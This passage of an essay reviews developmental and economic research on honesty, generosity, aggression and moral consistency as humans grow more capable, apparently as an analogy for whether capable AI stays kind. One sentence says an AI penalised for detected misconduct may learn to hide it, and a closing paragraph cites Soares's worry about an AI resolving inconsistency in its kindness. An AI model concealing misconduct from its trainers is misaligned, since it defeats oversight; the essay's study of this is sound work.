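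Samuel Oliner survived the Holocaust as a boy in Poland because a Catholic woman helped him. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he, his wife Pearl Oliner and their colleagues interviewed 406 people whose rescues Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, had authenticated. They also interviewed 126 people who had lived in the same countries during the war but had not rescued anyone. They asked both groups about their parents.

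Rescuers more often remembered their parents explaining things to them. Reasoning made up 21 per cent of the discipline that rescuers described, compared with 6 per cent for non-rescuers. Rescuers also recalled less physical punishment, and more of them said their parents had taught them to care about people of every kind. On this evidence, a toddler whose mother explains why her brother is crying might be a little more likely to help a stranger thirty years later.

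The Oliners judged that 52 per cent of the rescuers had first acted because they felt that a community they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network, expected it of them. Another 37 per cent had acted out of empathy for someone in distress, and 11 per cent on moral principle. This is some evidence against the idea that rescuers simply acted on a private value they had kept from childhood. Many still had people around them, or in mind, who would have thought less of them if they hadn't helped. Others did not, and some hid strangers for years without telling anyone.

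Opportunity mattered too. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish (2000) reanalysed the Oliners' interviews and found that people were far more likely to help if someone had asked them to. Some of those who rescued nobody may have been just as kind as the rescuers and never been asked. But Jews looking for a hiding place had good reason to ask people who seemed kind, so being asked depended partly on character.

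The interviews took place about forty years after the war, when the rescuers knew that the world considered them heroes. Someone who has received a medal for courage may trace that courage to a mother's patience, and a man who did nothing may remember his father as harsh because that helps explain his inaction. The Oliners could not check either memory against what the parents had done. They also could not interview rescuers who had been caught and killed, or those who had sent people away and later regretted it.

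Even if every memory were accurate, the upbringing that rescuers describe would seldom have been enough to make someone a rescuer. Well under 1 per cent of people in occupied Europe were rescuers. If having parents who explained things had tripled a child's chance of becoming one, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, then 997 of every 1,000 people raised that way would still have rescued nobody. Most of them were presumably kind enough to their neighbours in peacetime.

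## What happens to honesty and sharing as children grow more capable

Eisenberg's preschoolers became far more capable between sharing a toy in preschool and filling in a questionnaire as adults. A typical two-year-old can repeat about two digits in order, a seven-year-old about five and an adult about seven, according to a 1981 review by the psychologist Frank Dempster. Language, planning and self-control also improve dramatically. The human mind never changes this much again, so if growing intelligence reduces early kindness, kindness should decline during childhood.

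Childhood is an imperfect test of how growing ability affects behaviour. A girl of nine has had six more years of parents, friends and school than a girl of three, so a change in her behaviour may come from experience rather than ability. She also still lives among adults who are stronger and cleverer than she is. Researchers can deal with the first problem by training a single ability in some children and not in others, as they have done with theory of mind, the skill of working out what other people think, know and want.

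### Honest because they could not lie

For *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues looked for three-year-olds who had not yet begun to deceive. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter asked where the candy was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the wrong one. Winning ten candies earned a favourite sticker. The researchers kept the 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds.

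Some of these children, chosen at random, then had six short sessions about other people's minds. For example, an adult showed them a pencil box, let them discover that it held something else, and asked what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. The other children practised reasoning about quantities. Afterwards, the children taught about minds lied more in the hiding game than the others, and the difference lasted more than a month. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* quotes the researchers' view that the children had not simply memorised their lessons, since they applied them to a problem nobody had taught them to solve.

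Before the training, these children had looked perfectly honest, but only because they could not yet think of an alternative, so their honesty did not reflect a value. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because tricking the other player is the point of a hiding game, and a child who does so has not necessarily given up a principle.

Older children can use the same ability more kindly. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave nine- and ten-year-olds in China a disappointing present and picked 66 who had not pretended to like it. About half of them then discussed stories about misunderstandings, jokes and bluffs in four weekly lessons. Two weeks after the lessons ended, these children were more likely than a control group to spare the giver's feelings with a polite lie, but six months later the effect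 had faded.

Children don't need lessons to start lying. Victoria Talwar, a psychologist at McGill University, told 372 children aged four to eight not to look at a toy behind them, then left them alone with it for a minute. According to the university's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work*, 251 of them looked, and 167 of those then denied it. With each month of age, children were slightly less likely to look, but those who did were more likely to lie about it and better at keeping the lie going.

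Mind-reading is only modestly related to lying. In *Lying and Theory of Mind*, Lee and Imuta (2021) pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23. If the scores follow bell curves, about 57 of every 100 children in the better half at mind-reading are also in the half that lies more or lies better. The correlation was similar for self-serving and kind lies. It is also unclear which part of mind-reading matters. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 young children three times over about eight months. Understanding that people want different things predicted later lying, as did the ability to hold back an impulse. Understanding that people can hold false beliefs did not, although Ding's lessons had concentrated on it.

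### What punishment teaches

A child who can lie still needs a reason to. Talwar and Kang Lee studied three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. Teachers at one school beat pupils with a stick, slapped their heads and pinched them in public for offences as minor as forgetting a pencil. Teachers at the other scolded pupils, gave them time-outs, and sent them to the principal for serious offences. At each school, a local experimenter played a guessing game with each child and left the child alone with a toy they had been told not to look at.

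Most children at both schools looked at the toy, so the beatings had not made children at the harsh school noticeably better at resisting temptation. When the experimenter asked whether they had looked, nearly all of those from the harsh school lied, compared with just over half of those from the milder one. *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (University of Toronto, 2011) reports that the liars from the harsh school were also more convincing. When asked what the toy might be, they gave a wrong answer on purpose or pretended not to know, while other children blurted out its name. They lied about as well as children of six or seven in earlier studies.

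Parents had chosen these schools, and those who accept beatings at school may also beat their children at home, so the schools themselves may not be the cause. Following the same families over time helps a little with this problem. Ding, by then at the National University of Singapore (NUS), and Liwen Yu did this with 302 families with children aged seven to nine. According to the university's summary (NUS, 2026), harsh punishment at seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which in turn predicted harsher punishment at nine. Harsh punishment may therefore be both a cause of lying and a response to it.

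Talwar's study of 372 children, published with Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison in 2015, also tested what encourages children to confess. They were less likely to do so when they expected punishment than when the experimenter had told them that the truth would please her or that telling it was right. The younger children cared more about pleasing her, while the older ones responded better to the idea that honesty was right, as one would expect if they had begun to internalise it.

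Children also adjust their honesty to the way adults treat them. In *Follow the liar*, Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver (2014) lied to half of the children they tested before leaving them alone with a forbidden toy. School-age children who had been lied to were more likely to peek at the toy and to deny it afterwards. The lie had no such effect on preschoolers, perhaps because they didn't notice it or didn't draw any conclusion from it.

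A child who expects a beating for any fault she admits gains more from each successful lie, so she has more reason to practise lying and uses her growing abilities to hide what she does. The same danger arises when trainers penalise an AI for the misconduct they detect. Some children at the milder school also lied, so gentle treatment reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Bullies who understand people

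In *Social cognition and bullying*, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) gave 193 children aged seven to ten a set of stories and asked what the characters thought and felt. The ringleaders among the bullies scored higher than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. This challenged psychologists' earlier view that bullies hurt others because they understand them poorly. Understanding others could help a ringleader, who has to know which insult will hurt and which classmates will laugh at it.

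A later review by Imuta, Song and colleagues (2022) pooled 128 studies of the roles children play in bullying, covering 187,454 children and adolescents. Bullying had no overall relation to skill at mind-reading, but it was weakly associated with lower empathy (correlations between −0.11 and −0.22). Children who defended victims scored higher on both mind-reading and empathy.

An average of zero can hide real differences. Peeters, Cillessen and Scholte (2010), in *Clueless or powerful?*, identified 120 bullies among 806 eighth graders and found that some were popular and socially intelligent, while others were unpopular and less socially intelligent. Age may also matter. Monks (2000), in a doctoral thesis, found that young bullies were no better than other children at working out what people think, and tended to be physically strong and disliked. A five-year-old can bully with strength alone,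 but excluding someone from a group of friends takes more skill.

The contrast between empathy and mind-reading is also harder to interpret than it looks, because researchers mostly measured empathy with questionnaires and mind-reading with tests. Adults who know that a child is a bully may rate her empathy lower on a questionnaire, while a test of understanding is less prone to this bias.

Still, children who are better at mind-reading tend to be slightly kinder. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve and found a correlation of 0.19 between mind-reading and helping, cooperating or comforting. Under the same bell-curve assumption, 56 of every 100 children in the better half at mind-reading are also in the kinder half. The link was slightly stronger in children aged six and over.

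Mind-reading is thus about as closely related to kindness as to lying. The simplest explanation is that understanding people helps a child do whatever she already wants to do with them. If a girl can tell that her friend is jealous rather than tired, she can more easily cheer her up, or make her feel worse if that is what she wants.

### From hitting to gossip

Toddlers hit, bite and push more than people of any other age. Richard Tremblay, a Canadian psychologist, argued in 2000 that researchers had looked for the origins of violence in adolescence when they should have studied the first years of life. Physical aggression appears around the first birthday, usually peaks between two and four, and then declines. In Tremblay's view, children hit without having to learn how, just as toddlers seem to hand back a dropped pen without lessons, and they later learn to stop hitting.

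Côté, Tremblay and colleagues (2006) analysed mothers' reports on 10,658 Canadian children aged two to eleven. About 31 per cent seldom used force as toddlers and almost never did by age eleven. Another 52 per cent used it sometimes as toddlers and seldom later. The remaining 17 per cent or so kept using it often.

Growing ability probably explains part of the decline in aggression. *Co-occurring Trajectories of Direct Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors in Childhood* attributes the decline to better self-control, language and ways of settling conflicts. A boy who can say "it's my turn", for example, has less need to grab. The paper also reports that children keep roughly their rank even as nearly everyone becomes less aggressive. In *The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories*, most infants were seldom aggressive between 12 and 30 months.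 Infants with weaker self-control, attention and vocabulary at 12 months were more likely to start out moderately aggressive or to become more aggressive over that period.

But some of the aggression only changes form. Kaj Björkqvist, Kirsti Lagerspetz and Ari Kaukiainen (1992) studied Finnish schoolchildren and proposed that children move from hitting to insults and then, once they understand groups well enough, to gossip and exclusion. An eleven-year-old who persuades her friends to drop a classmate does real harm at little risk to herself, because she can deny that she meant any. Tracy Vaillancourt and colleagues (2007) found that about a third of Canadian children became more indirectly aggressive between the ages of two and ten, while the rest stayed at a low level. The fall in hitting therefore overstates how much gentler children become, though most of them do not gossip more as they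 hit less.

### Knowing what is fair

Refraining from harm requires less sacrifice than giving something away. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children aged three to eight at a Boston museum four scented stickers each, so an equal split was two. Some of the children could share their stickers with a child who would visit later, while others said how many they ought to share. In a second study, different children predicted how many they would share if they had the chance.

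| Age | Shared | Said they should share | Predicted they would share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 0.94 |
| 5–6 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 7–8 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.09 |

The youngest children knew the rule and applied it to themselves, but gave away less than a third as many stickers as they said they should. They also expected other children to give them more than half. Children of this age correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, so they did not intend to share fairly and then fail at the last moment.

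Smith and colleagues also tested self-control. Children had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. Older children did better at this and shared more, but once the researchers allowed for age, self-control no longer predicted sharing. The reasons children gave did match their behaviour. When asked why they had shared as they did, 20 per cent of the youngest children whose answers the researchers could classify mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81 per cent of the oldest. The rest talked about what they wanted. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that children may have made up these reasons afterwards to fit what they had done. Also, only eleven of the youngest group had a real chance to share.

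Feelings about wrongdoing seem to change over the same years. In an experiment by Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian (1988), four-year-olds typically expected a child who had stolen sweets to feel happy, because he had the sweets. Eight-year-olds mostly expected him to feel bad.

The results from the Boston children are encouraging for the upbringing comparison. A child who endorses equal shares but keeps most of the stickers is inconsistent, and on the coherence-based view, a more capable mind should settle such conflicts one way or another. A clever child could have settled this one by rejecting the rule, but the older children, on average, still endorsed it and gave more. However, few of them can have got there by careful reflection, and the study compared different children at each age, so it didn't show how any individual child changed.

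Children elsewhere did not all become more generous with age. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. In one game, a child could take two rewards for herself, or take one and give one to another child. In all six societies, children chose the generous option less often as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies differed more, as children came to behave more like the adults around them. When children gave up nothing by being generous, their generosity increased steadily with age in almost all the societies.

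A larger study shows why the paths may diverge. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) showed children in eight societies videos in which an adult called either the generous or the selfish option right (*Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development*). From middle childhood, at around age eight, children responded much more strongly to what they heard. They shared more when the adult called the generous option right and less when the adult called the selfish option right, according to an Arizona State University news report (ASU Now, *Choose the generous reward*, 2019). Differences between the societies emerged at about the same age.

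So children can become less generous as norms come to matter more to them, if they live where people think it fine to keep the larger share. In Boston, the same change looks like growing kindness. This fits Byrnes's idea of approval reward, in which people want to be what those they admire approve of. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Peter Blake and David Rand in which equal sharing rose with age even though the children chose in private, so wanting approval need not mean sharing only to impress whoever is watching.

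### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral development consisted mainly of better reasoning. He asked boys whether a man named Heinz should steal a medicine that might save his wife, who is dying of cancer. The druggist charges ten times what the medicine costs him to make, and Heinz can't raise the money. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons, regardless of whether they said yes or no.

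Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages. At the first, people judge an action wrong because it brings punishment ("he'll go to jail"). At the second, they think in terms of trading favours, so Heinz might steal the medicine if he wants his wife's company. At the third, they appeal to being a good husband in other people's eyes, and at the fourth, to the laws that hold society together. At the fifth, they see laws as agreements that people may change when the laws fail to protect basic rights. At the sixth, they appeal to principles that anyone could accept from any position, including the druggist's or the wife's. Kohlberg believed that people at each stage can resolve conflicts that they couldn't resolve at the previous one, so he expected them to pass through the stages in order and not slip back.

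Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1983) tested this by interviewing 58 Chicago-area boys, aged 10, 13 or 16 at the start, up to six times over twenty years. No one skipped a stage, and participants had moved down in only about one in twenty comparisons between successive interviews. By their thirties, most of the men were reasoning at the third or fourth stage. A small minority reached the fifth, and the sixth was so rare that the researchers dropped it from their scoring. The results are unusually regular for such a long study, and they show that moral reasoning, once gained, seldom disappears as people become more capable.

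But Kohlberg probably underestimated young children. According to *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, his theory places children of seven and eight at the stage of obeying to avoid punishment. Yet when three- and four-year-olds in Boston explained what they should share, 90 per cent of their classifiable reasons were about fairness or kindness. Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana found that preschoolers also distinguish morality from rules. Most say that leaving toys out would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. The Heinz story is long and remote from a child's life, so the answers may measure how well children can put a principle into words.

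Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg's theory, which was based on studies of boys, ranked justice above care for particular people and so undervalued the way many women reason. Lawrence Walker (1984) reviewed studies that used Kohlberg's interview and found few differences between the sexes in their scores. Gilligan's point about care still stands, because a test of justice doesn't measure reasoning about care. Culture is a harder problem for the theory. John Snarey (1985) reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries and found the first four stages in the expected order nearly everywhere, but hardly any sign of the fifth in village societies. Kohlberg's highest stages may describe how educated city dwellers reason more than they describe maturity. The twenty-year study did not test whether people who reason at a higher stage also behave better.

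### Giving when the other child can refuse

Children may share out of generosity or as a tactic. Nikolaus Steinbeis, Boris Bernhardt and Tania Singer (2012) separated these motives by having 174 children aged 6 to 13 divide poker chips, worth small gifts, with an anonymous child. In the dictator game, the other child had to accept the offer, but in the ultimatum game, the other child could refuse it, and then neither got anything.

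Suppose a boy gives away three of his ten chips in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, and five in the ultimatum game, where a refusal would leave him with nothing. Generosity can explain at most three of the five chips. He adds the other two to avoid a refusal. If he gave three in both games when he was six, he has since become shrewder but not kinder.

*Decision-making in social contexts in youth with ADHD* summarises results in which offers in the dictator game stayed about the same between ages 6 and 13, while offers in the ultimatum game rose. The ultimatum game alone would have given the false impression that children grow steadily more generous. The children who adapted their offers most were better at controlling impulses and made more use of a late-maturing region at the front of the brain. Intelligence did not explain the difference.

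In the ultimatum game, a six-year-old who makes a mean offer risks losing all her chips, so she is failing to look after herself as well as failing to share. Self-control helped older children avoid this mistake, but they gave no more than younger children when the recipient could not reject the offer. The experiment does not show that older children finally managed to act on a fairness they had long understood, which is the kinder reading given in the Max Planck Society's *Poor impulse control keeps children from sharing* (2012), an account from the researchers' own institute.

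Self-control may still matter for sincere giving. Steinbeis (2018) found that children aged six to nine shared less in the dictator game after a task that taxed their self-control. This is hard to reconcile with the Boston results, in which self-control explained nothing once age was taken into account. But the Boston task may have required little self-control, because children could keep the stickers in front of them without doing anything.

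### Which parts of kindness grow

Together, the sharing experiments suggest that sincere generosity rises until about seven or eight, at least in places like Boston, and then levels off. *Decision-making in social contexts in youth with ADHD* reports that children of eight or nine already give about as much in the dictator game as adolescents and adults do. Their minds keep improving for another decade, but average giving doesn't keep rising, as it should if generosity depended directly on ability, or fall once children become good at tactics, as it should if ability eroded generosity.

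Children keep getting more skilled at being kind as they grow. A ten-year-old can tell a polite lie about a present, notice that a classmate is being left out and guess what would help, none of which a toddler can do. Unkind children develop these abilities too. A child may also use them to do whatever her community calls good, in which case her kindness will be only as generous as that of the people she learned it from.

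Small children show a kind of honesty and openness that looks like virtue but fades as they grow. A three-year-old may be honest because she has never thought of lying. If she is honest at ten, it must be for some other reason, such as a belief that lying is wrong or a fear of being caught. Aggression also becomes less open, changing from bites that a teacher can see to rumours that the teacher may never trace.

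A child's good behavior before she could deceive anyone is therefore weak evidence of how she will behave later. Better evidence comes from occasions when she could have cheated and knew it, such as when the mentored children in Germany, then about twelve, guessed dice rolls silently. But even those children had parents and teachers who could overrule them in most things, and no child in these studies had become more capable than all the adults in charge of her.

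## Whether more intelligent adults are kinder and more consistent

Children gain experience as they gain ability, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two on kindness. Comparing adults of the same age avoids this problem. If one of two forty-year-old men scores higher on an intelligence test and is also kinder, age is not the reason, although his parents, schooling or income may be. The drawback is that even a very bright adult differs less in ability from his neighbours than a twelve-year-old does from a toddler.

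Intelligence could affect both how much people care about others and how consistent their choices are. Someone may be consistent without being kind, like a miser who keeps every penny, or kind without being consistent, like a person who gives to whichever charity last made her cry. The coherence-based view predicts that more capable minds will be more consistent, but whether they will also be kinder is a separate question.

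### Giving to strangers

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran the widest survey of generosity, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured altruism by asking people how much of a windfall they would donate and how willing they were to give to good causes. They had no test of cognitive ability, so they used people's ratings of their own maths skill. Each extra point on the eleven-point scale went with 0.044 standard deviations more altruism, so someone who answered 8 would score about 0.22 standard deviations above someone who answered 3. The correlation is small, but it was positive in almost every country.

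People who thought they were good at maths were also more patient and trusting, and more willing to take risks, return favours and take revenge. Some people may choose high numbers whatever the question, which would produce part of this pattern. This is less of a problem for the windfall question, but nobody had to hand over any money.

Swedish records are better on both counts, because they contain real test scores and real donations. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) studied more than 1.2 million men who had taken a cognitive test at 18 or 19, when they were called up for military service. For a few years charities reported donors to the tax agency, and these reports showed who had made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) between 2012 and 2015. The share of men who gave rose by 7.1 percentage points, or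 41 per cent, with each standard deviation of ability. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest.

For each standard deviation increase in intelligence, men were also 30 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to have an environmentally friendly car in the household. These are weaker signs of kindness, since a man can vote to lower his own taxes and choose a car to save money on fuel.

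Clever men often have clever parents, who may also have taught them to give. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins. Within a pair, a twin who scored one standard deviation higher in ability was 26 per cent more likely to give and 11 per cent more likely to vote. Things twins share therefore explained a good part of the original association, but a substantial part remained. Other differences between twins could explain some of that remainder. Elinder and Erixson did not separate identical from fraternal twins, so many pairs also differed in their genes, and one twin may have had better teachers or a more generous wife.

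Income and education could help explain the link between ability and giving. Richer people are slightly more generous in general, according to a large meta-analysis that Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, but income explained little of the link in the Swedish data. Erixson said in Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) that education plays an important role. In the final version of their paper, however, Elinder and Erixson (2025) found that most of the association remained after they allowed for education, income and family situation together.

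Results are less clear in experiments where people divide money with a stranger. Elinder and Erixson's review of laboratory games about giving and contributing to a group cites four studies in which more intelligent people were less generous, three in which they were more generous, and two that found no difference. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, called the evidence sparse and far from consistent.

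The answer can even depend on how ability is measured. In *Too smart to be selfish?*, Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2012) had American students play the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, and make a series of similar decisions for smaller amounts. Students with higher maths scores on the SAT, the college entrance test, gave more in both tasks. Students with higher grades gave less in the dictator game but more in the small decisions. The SAT is probably the better guide because grades reflect diligence as well as ability, and the result for grades is shaky because it changed with the stakes.

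Personality questionnaires suggest an even weaker connection. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) pooled 272 studies and found that intelligence was almost unrelated to agreeableness. More intelligent people may therefore be no warmer than others in daily life, even if they give more to charity. Giving to a distant cause requires thinking about people you cannot see, and intelligence might help more with that than with being pleasant to the people around you.

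### Caring and foresight

Cooperation is harder to interpret than a donation because it often benefits the person who cooperates. A more intelligent person may cooperate because she cares about her partner or because she is better at foreseeing the benefit to herself.

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,066 trainee truck drivers in the United States. In one game, two anonymous players had $5 each. The first could keep the $5 or send all of it to the second, who could then send back any amount up to $5. The researchers doubled any money sent. If both players sent $5, each ended with $10. If only the first did, the second ended with $15 and the first with nothing. Each driver made decisions for both roles, choosing in advance how to respond to each possible first move.

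Drivers with higher IQ scores were more likely to send the first $5. Sending it was a good investment as well as an apparent act of trust, because it brought back $7.46 on average. As a group, the drivers guessed that half of first movers would send the money, but 67 per cent did, and those with higher IQ scores guessed more accurately. After Burks and colleagues allowed for each driver's willingness to take risks and expected return, the link between IQ and sending shrank by about a quarter and was only marginally significant.

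The second player's decision is a better test of caring, because he gains nothing by returning money to someone he will never knowingly meet again. More intelligent drivers returned slightly more after receiving $5 (a correlation of 0.09) and less after receiving nothing (−0.17). They distinguished more sharply between people who had treated them well and people who hadn't, and the larger effect was that they gave less to those who hadn't.

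*Cognitive reflection* is the tendency to check an answer that comes easily to mind. In a typical test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the person must find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015) reports two studies in which people who did well on such questions trusted others with more money but were not significantly more trustworthy when others trusted them. Foresight alone could explain both results, because trusting others can earn a player money but being trustworthy in a single game does not.

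The clearest evidence about foresight comes from repeated games. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave British university students a test of abstract patterns, then invited the higher and lower scorers back on separate occasions, without telling them why, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12.

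After every round, the game had a three in four chance of continuing, so a player could expect three more rounds on average. Defecting gained a player 2 points at once. But if the partner responded by defecting from then on, the player lost 23 points (48 − 25) in each later round, or 69 points over three rounds.

Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. As they played more games with new partners, the higher scorers came to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at around 40 per cent. Much of the difference came from lower scorers who defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but ended the cooperation. The higher scorers were at least as likely as the lower scorers to respond to a defection by defecting.

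The higher scorers did not seem to care more about their partners. When Proto and colleagues asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to one in two, cooperation was similarly low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers. If the higher scorers had cooperated out of a general wish to treat others well, they should have kept cooperating in the shorter games.

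Agreeable students cooperated more at first, but this effect soon faded while the effect of ability grew. Warmth may get people to start cooperating when they know little about each other, and ability may then help them continue when cooperation earns them more. Other people still benefited from that ability. In sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, both groups cooperated more and their earnings converged, so the abler players do not appear to have gained at the others' expense. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more in repeated games for every additional 100 points on their college's average SAT score, though selective colleges also differ from others in wealth and many other ways.

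The players in the mixed sessions did not know one another's scores. In a later experiment, reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed the scores, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. Higher-scoring players trusted their partners less when they knew the partners had scored lower. In another game, both players did better by agreeing than by disagreeing, but each preferred a different agreement, like a couple choosing between the opera and a boxing match. When the two agreements were not very unequal, higher-scoring players who knew the scores tried to force the one they preferred. These results are the least reassuring of all these experiments, and they come from the one that most resembles a capable mind dealing with a mind it knows is weaker.

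### Violent crime

The absence of cruelty is a low standard of kindness, but researchers can measure it in a whole population. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by …*, linked the conscription test scores of 700,514 Swedish men to their criminal records up to 2009. They counted offences such as assault, robbery and threats, but not sexual crimes. Men never convicted of violence scored an average of 5.2 on the test's nine-point scale, compared with 3.8 for convicted men.

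The researchers expressed the association as a coefficient of −0.19 for each point on the scale. If a man with an average score has a 5.5 per cent chance of a conviction for violence, the coefficient implies a chance of about 2.4 per cent for a man who scores two points, or one standard deviation, higher. Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and the size of the home town hardly changed the association.

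Comparing brothers changed the coefficient much more. It shrank to −0.16 between half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 between half-brothers who grew up together, and −0.10 between full brothers. At −0.10, two extra points would lower the chance from 5.5 to about 3.6 per cent. So the more family background two brothers shared, the less well the difference in their scores predicted which of them would be violent.

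Some of this fall is an artefact, because test scores depend partly on luck, such as whether someone has a headache on the day. Luck differs as much between brothers as between strangers, but ability differs less, so luck makes up a larger share of the difference between brothers' scores. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, for a test of ordinary reliability, this would reduce the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The rest of the fall must come from other family factors that affect both ability and violence, such as a chaotic home or shared genes.

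When full brothers were compared, about half of the association remained. That half may be an effect of ability, perhaps because a boy who does well at school has more to lose, or it may come from other differences between brothers, including the half of their variable genes that they do not share. Clever offenders may also avoid conviction, although earlier research found the same link when people reported their own offences. In both Swedish studies, abler men behaved better, and comparing relatives weakened the link without removing it. But men can avoid violence because they foresee the consequences, which is also why Proto's students kept cooperating.

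### Choices that fit one ranking

Economists call a person's choices consistent when a single ranking of the possible outcomes could explain all of them. The ranking can be selfish, generous or anything in between.

Suppose Maya has 12 tokens, each worth £1 to whoever gets it. She keeps 2 and gives 10 to a stranger, so she has £2 and he has £10. Next she has 8 tokens, each worth £1 to her but £2 to the stranger. She keeps 7 and gives him 1, so she has £7 and he has £2.

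In the first game, Maya could have kept £7 and given the stranger £2, with tokens to spare, but she chose £2 for herself and £10 for him. In the second game, she could have chosen that same split by keeping two tokens and giving five, with one left over, but she chose £7 for herself and £2 for him. No single ranking of the two splits fits both choices, so they are inconsistent. It is also hard to say how generous she is, because she gave the most when giving cost her the most.

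James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) gave 176 students a set of choices like these and found that only about one in ten ever contradicted themselves. Nearly a quarter were purely selfish, and they were as consistent as anyone. Most people can therefore be consistent in a simple game like this, so greater intelligence has little room to improve their consistency.

Ability makes a bigger difference in harder choices. Burks and colleagues asked their truck drivers to choose between a lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or $2, and a fixed payment that rose from one question to the next. A driver who prefers a guaranteed $5 to the lottery should also prefer a guaranteed $6, so a consistent driver switches from the lottery to the fixed payment at most once. Drivers in the top quarter on IQ were about 25 per cent more likely to be consistent than those in the bottom quarter. When the choice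 was between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, the difference was about 15 per cent.

These drivers were choosing only for themselves. Chen and colleagues studied choices that affected someone else, and found some evidence that students with higher SAT scores and grades chose more consistently. This is modest support for the coherence-based view's claim that capable minds have more orderly preferences. Students with higher maths scores were also more generous, so the study doesn't support the fear that more orderly preferences make people less kind. But the students were dividing only a few dollars, and didn't have to settle a serious conflict between kindness and something else they wanted.

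### Judging like cases alike

A second meaning of consistency is judging like cases alike, which is closer to what most people mean by fairness. Someone who does this changes her verdict only when a morally relevant fact changes. A landlord fails this test if he evicts one tenant for paying late but forgives another because they went to the same school, although a stable ranking that favours old schoolmates could explain both decisions.

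Researchers usually measure consistency by changing a detail that ought not to matter. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) told some American students that a particular German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the people in another car in a crash, and 78 per cent said the United States should ban it. They told other students that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous, and only 51 per cent said Germany should ban it. Students with high SAT scores favoured their own country about as much as students with lower scores.

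Cognitive ability seems to matter more for consistency when people can see two similar cases at once. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will save 200 of them for certain. People like the same programme less when they are told that 400 will die. When students answered both versions, Stanovich and West found that those who made the same choice each time had somewhat higher SAT scores. When each student saw only one version, the wording affected higher-scoring students about as much as the others. In ordinary life people rarely see similar cases side by side, so greater ability may seldom make them more consistent in this way.

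People can make their moral judgments more consistent without making them kinder. Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro, David Tannenbaum and Peter Ditto (2009) asked people whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save many others. Politically liberal participants were more willing to sacrifice him when he had a name typical of white Americans than when he had one typical of black Americans. When the same people then saw the other version, they stuck to their first answer. They evidently believed in treating the two men alike, but whether that meant sacrificing both or neither depended on which man they read about first.

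This is a small human example of what worries Soares about an AI that notices a discrepancy in its own kindness. The participants valued consistency, but the answer they stayed consistent with depended on chance. Uhlmann and colleagues did not measure ability, so their experiment doesn't show whether more intelligent people would have reconsidered their first answer instead of repeating it.

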